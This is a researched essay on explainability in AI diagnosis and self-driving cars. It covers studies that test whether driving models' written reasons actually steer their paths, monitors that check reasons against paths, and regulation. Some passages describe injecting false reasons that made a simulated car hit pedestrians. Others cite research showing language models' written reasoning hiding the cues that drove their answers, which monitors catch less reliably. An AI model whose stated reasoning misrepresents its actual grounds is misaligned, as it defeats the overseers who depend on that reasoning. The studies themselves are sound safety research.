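A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 shows how much could be at stake. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in stages instead of receiving all the facts at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the software coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the answers come in.

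Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

Suppose the first result held for real patients, and a hospital kept relying on its doctors instead of the software because they could explain their reasoning. Of every 100 patients with very hard cases, 47 fewer would get the right diagnosis, which would be hard to justify to those patients on grounds of respect or self-advocacy. If providing explanations instead lowered the software's accuracy by two percentage points, two more patients in 100 would be misdiagnosed. Whether to require explanations would then depend on what they achieved, since they might let doctors catch more than two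 errors.

In diagnosis, patients can often have both accuracy and good reasons to accept the result. If the software suggests a rare infection, a doctor can order a laboratory test for it. A clear positive result supports the diagnosis, even if nobody knows how the software reached it. This kind of check isn't possible when a decision must be made immediately, as when a self-driving car brakes for a cyclist.

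The study's figures are also less decisive than they look. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised an earlier version, in which the system scored 85.5% and 21 doctors scored 20%, because the doctors had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The published study partly addresses this objection. Doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, so most of the gap remained. 박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the study tested internists and general practitioners, whereas specialists or teams would handle such cases in a real hospital.

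Simulated cases leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. Real patients may forget when their pain began, hide how much they drink or refuse a biopsy. The hardest cases all came from people with unusual conditions, so results on them can't show how often the software would alarm someone who only needed rest. Like other averages, the accuracy figures don't reflect how serious each mistake was. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation didn't establish what happened to patients.

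The study's simulated patients didn't have to consent to treatment. A real patient facing surgery may want to know how sure the diagnosis is, what else it could be, and what would happen if she waited. The study can't show whether she would get useful answers, or whether they would change her choice.

Some evidence from real patients is consistent with Microsoft's. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on 76 cases from the hospital's emergency department. It matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The model gave second opinions, so the study doesn't show what would happen if it acted alone. Microsoft is working with the same hospital on a study of its own system with patients.

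### What people say they want

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 150 Americans about three imaginary kinds of AI. One couldn't explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs accurately, but one reasoned in ways that could feel foreign to people, while the other reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. Participants chose between the three for 16 uses, assuming all were equally accurate.

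A clear majority preferred the humanlike system in five of the 16, including decisions about bail, scarce medical resources and military targets. For spotting credit card fraud and fixing software, participants leaned towards the system with unfamiliar reasoning. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, they leaned towards the one that could give no explanation, though many had no preference.

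The survey then asked about two life-and-death uses in more detail. In one, participants imagined buying their family a driverless car that might have to choose between its passengers and a cyclist who had fallen in front of it. In the other, they imagined running a hospital that used AI to decide who got a kidney. Most considered accuracy essential in both. More than half rated truthful explanations, easily understandable explanations and the ability to adjust the system's reasoning as essential or very desirable. More than a quarter thought it essential that the system make the decision they would make themselves if they had enough time and information.

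When participants ranked six systems for each use, the same three came top in the same order:

1. Humanlike reasoning that was easy to understand and that they could modify.
2. Humanlike reasoning that was easy to understand but that they couldn't modify.
3. Unfamiliar reasoning that was easy to understand and that they could modify.

The question about clear explanations concerned how the car would decide, in terms the buyer could see before any accident, so the answers are better evidence of demand for a statement of priorities than for an account of one crash. Respondents were also imagining themselves as buyers, whereas a cyclist may not want the owner to be able to change whom the car protects. Germany's rules wouldn't let an owner put the passengers first.

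The survey can't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation, because Keswani and colleagues told participants to assume equal accuracy in every comparison. In the rankings, "accuracy" meant how well the system's decisions matched the participant's own, not how many lives it saved. Keswani and colleagues accept that a dramatically more accurate system could be worth choosing for that reason alone. To measure the trade-off, researchers would have to offer, for example, an unexplained system that is right 95% of the time and an explained one that is right 90% of the time, then vary the gap until people switched.

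In seven studies with 2,475 participants, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people valued AI they could understand, especially when stakes were high and resources scarce. But in those same conditions, they put accuracy first when they had to choose between accuracy and understanding. This suggests surveys that hold accuracy equal overstate how far people would insist on reasons, though it doesn't show how many deaths or missed diagnoses they would accept to get them.

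The choice also seems to depend on what people could do with an explanation. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) asked two British citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who heard from experts and deliberated, to weigh accuracy against explanations. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations help people improve their future prospects. That reason applies more to a rejected job applicant, who can use an explanation before applying again, than to a stroke patient, who mainly needs an accurate diagnosis.

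## Do a machine's stated reasons show why it acted?

A driving model's written reasons are not yet reliable evidence of why it chose a path. In the model that researchers have tested most, changing the written reason changes the path, but far less than removing the camera images does. Even when the reason is sound, the path often doesn't match it. All of this evidence comes from research models that anyone can download and run. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo don't release their driving software, so we can't assume the results hold for their cars.

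### How a model writes a reason and plans a path

Most of the tests use Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in March 2026. It works in four steps:

1. A large neural network takes in camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. The network writes a sentence, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red."
3. A second component, the path generator, draws on the network's internal records of both the images and the sentence. It starts with a random path and refines it in several passes.
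4. The model outputs the car's planned positions for the next 6.4 seconds. The car begins to follow them, and the process starts again a tenth of a second later.

The path therefore has three inputs:

path = f(images, recent motion, written reason)

This design does not force the path generator to make much use of the third input. Engineers train the model on recorded drives, and the images usually contain most of what it needs to predict what the driver did. If the light is red, the path generator can learn to brake from the image of the light alone. The sentence would then be true, but the car would have stopped without it.

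Other models connect their written reasoning to the planned path differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its path as one sequence of symbols. ORION answers three questions about the scene, but its planner works from a compressed internal signal instead of the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that when a separate component plans the path, the text may be a rationalisation after the fact.

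NVIDIA tried to prevent this through its training data. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the company's paper on an earlier version, each written reason in the data is tied to a specific driving decision, includes only the factors behind that decision, and leaves out later events, which the model could not have seen. Better examples teach a model which reasons go with which paths, but it can still learn to write good reasons and plan good paths without using one to produce the other.

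### Rewriting the reasons

The direct way to test whether a model's stated reason affects its action is to change the reason and keep everything else the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), at the South Korean university KAIST, did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reason, replaced the text with an altered version and had the model plan a new path from the same images.

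Some alterations changed the meaning of the driving decision. The researchers had a language model rewrite it, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", used a fixed template to negate it, or inserted a decision from another scene. Two others removed the meaning by deleting the text or replacing it with dots of the same length.

A network may react to any change in its input, even a harmless change of wording. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. To compare models, they divided the result by the effect of blanking the cameras:

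effect of a changed reason = (path change with the altered reason − path change with a paraphrase) ÷ path change with blank cameras

The path change is the average distance between the old and new paths. The researchers used 349 recorded driving events from NVIDIA and 799 scenes from DriveLM, another driving dataset. Their measurements give these percentages:

| Model and scenes | Reason deleted | Replaced with dots | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
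|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |

Deleting the text moved AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than changing its meaning did. Changing the stated decision moved ORION's path slightly less than paraphrasing did. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning. Deleting its stated reason moved its path no further than paraphrasing did, so the model could plan its usual path without a reason, but a wrong reason could still change that path.

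Whether 14–19% is a small effect depends on the comparison. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and a model that still drove mainly by its words afterwards would be dangerous. In absolute terms, the rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about two metres further than a paraphrase did. A shift of that size sideways could make a car hit a cyclist, while the same shift along the road after six seconds of driving would usually matter much less. The measure doesn't distinguish sideways shifts from shifts along the road, or show whether the path moved in the direction the new reason implied.

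Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasons never treated the erased object as still there, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. But the planned path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but it planned roughly the same path.

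### Agreement without causation

A simpler test is to check whether the car goes in the direction stated in its text. Manalu and colleagues took every scene in which a model's text clearly stated left or right, and checked which side its path ended on. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM.

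AutoVLA therefore did much better on agreement, although changing its stated decision barely affected its path. Both results can hold because the words and the path could have a common cause. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with its images, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the words "turn left" and a path to the left. A passenger who reads the same map as the driver can likewise announce every turn correctly without influencing any of them. To find out whether the words helped produce the path, researchers have to change only the words and keep everything else fixed.

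A machine's stated reasons can also influence its action without matching it. Alpamayo-1.5's words have some influence on the car's path, but the images have more, so the path can contradict the words. A faithful explanation must both describe what the car does and help cause it.

The figure of 71 in 155 probably makes Alpamayo-1.5 look worse than it is, because Manalu and colleagues measured left and right from the direction the car was facing at the start, which can mislead when the road bends. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which the model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. The car did move left within its lane, from about a metre right of centre to half a metre left of it. But the lane curved right, so the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. On a curve, this method can easily miss a small nudge, though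 not a full left turn.

A machine's stated intentions can match its actions and still be a misleading guide to why it acted. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested the driving model ORION in *VLADriveBench*. They compared its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed with what the car did, and found the two compatible in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance. But when they replaced the model's text with a statement that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and the car should stop, the car drove faster, at an average of 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5.

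One of ORION's own texts slowed it down, but so did the same words in random order, and repeating the word "depicts" slowed it about twice as much. The text clearly affected ORION's path, but not through its meaning. Checking only whether the path changed when the words changed would have missed this, which is why the paraphrases and shuffled texts matter.

Researchers developed these tests on language models, whose written reasoning has similar faults. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. This pattern and other hidden cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, but the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned them. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that on some tasks the final answer hardly changed. More recent work cited by Yu and colleagues found that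 people or software monitoring a model's reasoning can catch a change in behaviour much more reliably when it comes from an explicit instruction than from a subtle influence. A car's camera images are full of subtle influences, so there is little reason to expect driving models to do better.

### Two studies that disagree about Alpamayo-1.5

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which things in a scene affect the car. Suppose a car is crossing a junction on a green light, with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a van parked at the roadside. The light is affecting the car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the van doesn't matter. The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about such differences, including some about what would have happened if the light had been red.

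They tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models that handle images and text. A general-purpose model scored highest, at 70.6%, and the best driving model scored 69.3%. Guessing would have scored 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, well below chance, although answers in an unreadable format were counted as wrong. Across the 13 models, answering these questions well was almost uncorrelated with predicting paths accurately.

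The models also planned paths for imaginary changes to a scene. In 89% of these cases, a model called RecogDrive planned essentially the same path as for the real scene. Other models overreacted to the changes. These results show that a model can't reliably identify causes when asked, which makes its explanations less trustworthy, but they don't show whether the reasons it gives while driving affect its path.

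Chembu and colleagues ran a separate experiment on a single scene of a car accelerating through a green light. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 five different reasons, calling for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. None of them measurably changed the path, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's recent motion from the model. They concluded that the written reasoning was "ornamental".

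Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for the same model. In a driving simulator, they replaced the reason the model gave on an empty road with a sentence telling it to stop for a car in its lane. This shortened the model's planned path for the next two seconds by an average of 0.39 metres. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one telling the model to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The path's length therefore changed in the direction the sentences called for, which the KAIST measure could not show.

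When the car drove with the false reason in place at every step, the small changes added up, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than it would have with its own reasons.

Several differences in method could explain the conflict:

- **The number of scenes.** Chembu and colleagues used one, while Nguyen and colleagues repeated their main test hundreds of times on two roads. One scene can show that the words sometimes have no effect, but not that they never do.
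- **The images.** Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real camera footage, and the simulator's artificial images probably make it rely less on what it sees and more on its words. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of their effects as upper limits. Chembu and colleagues used real photographs.
- **The measurement.** Chembu and colleagues mainly judged whether the plotted paths fanned out. A difference of 0.39 metres would be easy to miss on a plot, and a single plan can't show how the differences build up as the car drives.
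- **The way the new text entered the model.** The path generator doesn't read the sentence as a person would. It draws on the network's internal record of it, so replacing the visible words has an effect only if that record changes too. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the record as if the model had written the new sentence itself. They checked the procedure by reinserting the model's own sentences, which left the path exactly the same.

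The images can't fully explain why Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't follow its words, because the path still didn't follow them when the researchers hid the images. This makes it more likely that a difference in how the text entered the model contributed, though nobody has tested this.

The KAIST results suggest that the words have a real but limited influence. They come from hundreds of recorded scenes in the format Alpamayo-1.5 was built for, with a paraphrase as a control. They show an effect of 14–19%, whereas the single-scene experiment showed none.

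### When faithful reasoning is dangerous

If a car's stated reasons help to steer it, false reasons can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on a simulated road and repeatedly inserted a false reason, that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With its own reasons, the car had always stopped. With the false one, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the false reason had no effect. Stated reasons seem to matter most when the danger is hard to see, which is also when they are most likely to be wrong.

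The model makes such mistakes by itself. On an empty suburban road in the simulator, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced its reasons with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. The original explanation was faithful, so an engineer reading it would have learned why the car had stopped, even though nothing on the road required it to stop.

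By contrast, false statements about a pedestrian don't make ORION brake. Mistakes in its reasoning therefore do less harm in that respect, but the reasoning is useless as an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting how much the reasoning can influence safety-critical decisions, or checking it for invented objects before it reaches the path generator.

### Checking the path against the words while driving

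A mismatch between the text a self-driving car generates and its planned path could serve as a warning, even if the text didn't produce the path. If the text describes the car stopping at a crossing but the path continues through it, at least one of them is probably wrong.

Yu and colleagues at the University of Virginia studied this using 150 reasons from Alpamayo-1.5, each paired with a path. They ran the model in scenes reconstructed from real drives and first judged each reason without looking at its path. They counted a reason as reliable only if it fit what was visible, called for a safe manoeuvre and made sense.

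A third of the model's reasons were judged unreliable, most of them because they described something that wasn't there or that the images didn't support. In routine driving, 61 of 75 reasons for keeping to a lane were judged reliable, but only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes were.

Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that did not match them. So only 74 of the original 150 pairs, about half, had both a reliable reason and a matching path. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the proportion could be quite different in ordinary traffic.

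Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matched ones: 7 of 26 (27%) compared with 2 of 74 (3%). The numbers are small, and one person did most of the labelling, but the difference is large enough to make the link worth pursuing.

To detect mismatches automatically, Yu and colleagues gave each reason and path to a second AI model, which scored how well they matched. The model did better with information about the lane, because it could then distinguish a swerve from a bend in the road. The best version found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs.

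Used as a safety alarm, that version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. Most of these false alarms were real mismatches that were harmless. For example, a car's stated plan might be to change lanes, but the car stays in its lane. Even a perfect detector of mismatches would have flagged 19 safe paths.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem on the road, where unsafe paths are rarer. If one path in 1,000 were unsafe and the detector performed as it did in the study, it would raise about 250 false alarms for every real one. With ten new paths a second, the car would get about two false alarms every second. Braking hard each time would endanger everyone behind it.

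In a test with a smaller AI model as the judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that identified genuine mismatches from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. A company could also use the alarms to choose which drives engineers examine later, when a false alarm would only waste time.

The two language-model judges that the researchers timed were also far too slow for a car that plans ten times a second. With lane information, one typically took about 4 seconds per path and the other about 30. A different kind of model, which picks an answer without writing anything, took about a tenth of a second but flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths.

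The check also depends on the stated reason being reliable, which people had established beforehand in this study. If a model reports a clear gap that isn't there and then steers into it, the reason matches the path and the check misses the error. Nobody has yet tested whether acting on the alarms would make a car safer. Alpamayo-1.5 also has a successor, released in August 2026, that may behave differently.

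### Training for faithfulness

Engineers usually reward a driving model for planning good paths and hope that its reasons will improve too. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 responses from two versions of the driving model Alpamayo, one from before such training and one from after. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

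They then trained a driving model of their own with an extra reward for consistency. The model had to describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and plan a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, checked five links:

1. Does the description fit the image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the named manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the named manoeuvre?
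5. Does the path fit the justification?

The last check catches paths that match the manoeuvre but not the reason for it. If the reason is that a cyclist needs more room, a path that changes lanes only after passing the cyclist would fail.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the trained model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a version trained only to plan accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert. The trained model's planned paths were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 for the version trained on accuracy alone.

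The gain over the second-best version is modest, and the evaluation wasn't entirely independent, because Google's Gemini both produced the labels used to train Pinocchio and graded the final results. Human annotators usually agreed with Gemini, but the training could still have taught the model to match quirks in Gemini's judgments.

The researchers also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model both recognised the hazard in its text and responded to it in its path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. These counts are too low to show a real difference between the models, and both failed in almost every scene.

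Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing every check doesn't prove that the reasons produced the path. A model could learn to write reasons that fit a path it had worked out in some other way. To rule this out, someone would have to rewrite the trained model's reasons, as Manalu and colleagues did, and see whether the path changed to match.

Rewarding a model for agreement between its words and its path may also have side effects. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained this way, scored 34 percentage points lower on Chembu and colleagues' questions than a general-purpose model from the family it was built on. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward tied its reasoning too closely to typical driving, but this is only a hypothesis, because the three models they compared differed in their training. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that Alpamayo-1.5's words influenced its path much more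 than the earlier version's words did, and they credit the same training.

### Attribution methods

Engineers can try to work out afterwards which parts of the input mattered, instead of asking the model for its reasons. These attribution methods produce images like the coloured X-rays that Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues criticised. One kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another hides parts of the image and runs the model again.

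Both kinds examine the model directly, so the result doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, but they can still mislead. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned values with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some methods still produced almost the same picture, so the picture could not have shown what the network had learned.

Hiding one thing at a time also fails when a decision has two sufficient causes. Suppose a car stops for a red light while a cyclist is crossing in front of it. If an engineer hides either one, the car still stops for the other, so she would conclude that neither mattered. A technique based on Shapley values, borrowed from game theory, avoids this by averaging each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. Whichever is added first makes the car stop, and each is first in half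 the orders, so each gets half the credit.

That answer is fairer, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 objects in view there are more than a million, so in practice engineers estimate the result from a sample. A score of one half for the cyclist also doesn't show whether the network recognised a cyclist or just something moving.

Some newer driving models reason visually instead of in words. Tang and colleagues reviewed 130 methods, including models that mark the object they need to avoid or generate an image of what the road will look like in a few seconds. They point out that the words for a rubbish bin and a stalled car have little in common, but a driver avoids both in the same way. A box drawn around the obstacle also shows its position, which a sentence describes poorly. To find out whether the model used the box to choose its path, researchers would still have to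 move the box and see whether the path moved too.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks explaining opaque models after the fact is the wrong approach for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 paper, she argued that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who can't tell that it is wrong.

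Rudin wants people to use models they can read in the first place, and she disputes that this sacrifices accuracy. Her best example involves COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues found a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Florida. Anyone can apply the rules by hand and object to them, for instance because they use the defendant's sex.

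Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions based on a table of facts, such as lending. A camera image consists of millions of numbers that mean nothing individually, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can recognise a cyclist in the rain. Her group has built image-recognition networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so that a network identifies a bird because its head resembles one in a stored example. These networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones on birds and car models, but driving is a much harder task.

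A car can benefit from her argument even if only part of its system is readable. An explicit planner, which scores possible paths with a cost function, can be read even if the network that detects the cyclist can't. An investigator could then establish that the planner braked because the estimated risk to the cyclist was too high, though not why the detector placed the cyclist where it did. A single network that goes straight from images to a path has no separate planner to read.

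### Explicit rules around a network

Engineers can also leave the network unreadable and restrict it with rules people can read. The network outputs a path, a separate program checks it against fixed limits, and a simpler controller takes over if the path exceeds one.

The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. One rule sets the smallest safe gap to the car in front. In simplified form:

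minimum gap = distance covered while reacting + own braking distance − braking distance of the car in front

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 mph. The rear car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 6.7 metres while reacting and 22.5 while braking, and the front car needs 11.2 metres to stop. The minimum gap is therefore about 18 metres.

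If the car brakes because the gap has shrunk to 15 metres and the rule requires 18, giving that as the reason is a simple and faithful explanation, since the rule did cause the braking. The braking rates that the rule assumes are also public choices that people can dispute.

But the rules explain the car's behaviour only when they intervene. Otherwise, within the rules' limits, the network determines how much room to leave a cyclist. Like the weights in a cost function, the rules can't help if the car fails to recognise the danger.

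Simple rules can also be poor at picking out dangerous paths. Yu and colleagues tested one that flagged a path whenever another road user was within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and 33 of the 91 safe ones. The best check of the car's stated reasons against its path did better on both counts. They used the rule as a baseline, and a more complete set of rules might do considerably better.

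### Reading the network's internal activity

The most ambitious alternative is to examine the network's internal activity. Researchers record this activity while the network processes many images and search for patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a pedestrian near the kerb. They can train a simple program to identify the pattern. The program's output then indicates whether the network has detected the pedestrian, regardless of the explanation the network writes.

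A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so after finding a pattern, researchers have to strengthen or suppress it and see whether the car brakes earlier or later. Manalu and colleagues applied the same test of causation to words.

Some tools, developed mostly for language models, translate a network's internal activity into text. These translations can also sound right and be wrong, but they have one advantage over a model's own stated reasons because they start from the activity that produces the behaviour. If some of a driving model's activity were translated as "slowing down for a cyclist", engineers could suppress that activity, rerun the model on the same recording and see whether the car still slowed down.

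## What must a maker of driverless cars explain, and to whom?

A maker of driverless cars must convince officials that its cars are safe enough to drive, and in most places must report serious crashes. It rarely has to tell the public what its cars protect first. People injured by a car may receive compensation without learning why it acted as it did, and they often need a court's help to see the car's data.

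### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 covers places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group of countries that includes the United States, Canada and China. The global regulation has no legal force in a country until that country adopts it into its own law (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*).

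Regulation 185 isn't in force yet either. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had instead forecast that the rules would take effect about a month after the article was published.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that both texts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the maker's own safety processes, safety argument and monitoring. The table lists the main duties and what each could reveal about how a car makes decisions.

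| Duty | What the maker must do | What it could reveal about reasoning or priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Which hazards the maker considered and how much risk it accepted |
| Safety management system | Run audited processes for controlling risk throughout the system's life | How the company makes decisions about risk, but not why a car made a manoeuvre |
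| Human benchmark | Show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | What the maker counts as "careful" |
| In-service monitoring | Report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year | What went wrong and how often |
| Data recorder | Store safety-relevant data | What the car did, and some of what it detected |

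As Sandhu and colleagues summarise them, none of these duties requires a maker to publish its priorities or explain a manoeuvre to the person it affected.

A safety case comes closest to a statement of priorities. For the cyclist who falls in front of a car, the maker might claim that its cars avoid such collisions at least as often as a careful driver would. To support this, it would argue that they slow down near cyclists and react quickly, citing simulations, track tests and road trials. Under the draft global regulation, officials could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They could also ask why the cars don't slow down more, but the cyclist has no similar chance to question the maker.

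A safety case can also be a bad argument. In 2006 a British air force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Outside reviewers are more likely to challenge that assumption, which is a reason to let people besides the maker and one authority read a safety case.

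The human benchmark is also open to interpretation. Guidance proposed for the UN rules would have makers explain how they define and apply it, without treating any one method as best, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The choice of benchmark can decide whether a crash counts as a failure. An older UN regulation on motorway lane keeping includes a model driver who takes 1.15 seconds to notice a car cutting in and start braking. A respondent to a British consultation said courts accept 1.6 seconds as reasonable.

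Suppose a cyclist falls 31 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 30 mph and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 1.15 seconds stops after about 28 metres. A driver who takes 1.6 seconds hits the cyclist at about 15 mph. A maker that used the slower driver as its benchmark could call that crash unavoidable.

The UN rules also assume that a car's software won't learn and change its own behaviour on the road, so investigators should be able to rerun the version that was driving.

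### Britain's draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which it will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, contains ten draft principles on matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The safety standard is again a careful and competent human driver. The department decided against a numerical target, partly because early deployments would be too small to show whether a company had met it.

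The sixth principle, the most relevant to priorities, is that cars should seek to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This could count against path A in the earlier example, where the cyclist bears all the risk and the passenger none. But the draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so each maker would have to interpret it, and the principles don't call for makers to publish their interpretations.

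None of the ten principles deals with explainability. In its June 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, the Department for Transport called explainability a "core enabler of regulating AI safety" but thought it belonged elsewhere in the rules. It noted that research was still developing, and expected explanations to help regulators and accident investigators. It said only that it "may" set expectations for companies in the wider framework.

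The department's summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that 61% of those who answered the question agreed with this approach and 26% disagreed. The same question covered leaving out principles on cyber security and on driving without human monitoring, so the percentages don't measure views on explainability alone. Only 61 people and organisations answered it, and the consultation as a whole received no responses from universities or disability groups.

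Respondents who wanted a principle on explainability argued that people need to understand why these cars behave as they do in order to trust them. They also thought that omitting one could weaken ethical oversight and make unfair treatment harder to detect. The government's decision to omit it has some logic, since an unexplainable car can still drive safely, and the principles are mainly for judging whether a car can. But the omission makes the rules elsewhere more important. The June 2026 draft repeats that explainability is "best dealt with elsewhere". It directs readers to the government's emerging approach to cyber security, but gives no equivalent for explainability.

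The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have since published a final version or announced a decision to restore explainability. Parliament must approve the statement, and the government expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

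### Testing behaviour instead of the mechanism

The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that these rules respond to opacity. Officials can't fully inspect how such a car will behave in the real world or verify it in a laboratory, so they test the behaviour of the whole system in chosen scenarios instead of the mechanism of each part.

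Eriksson starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity in algorithms: companies keep them secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and machine learning produces models that even experts struggle to follow. He adds a fourth source, behaviour that emerges only when a car meets other road users. Even someone who understood every line of a car's software might not foresee how it would behave around an impatient driver reacting to it.

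European regulators manage this uncertainty by restricting where a car may drive and monitoring it after approval. Eriksson concludes that testing never really ends, and that the public have become subjects of an experiment on the road.

Regulators also monitor medical treatments after approving them, but a patient in a drug trial is told about the risks and can refuse to take part, while a cyclist can't refuse to share the road with driverless cars. The comparison therefore supports giving the public more information than they now get under European approval, such as the limits of each company's cars and the faults found so far.

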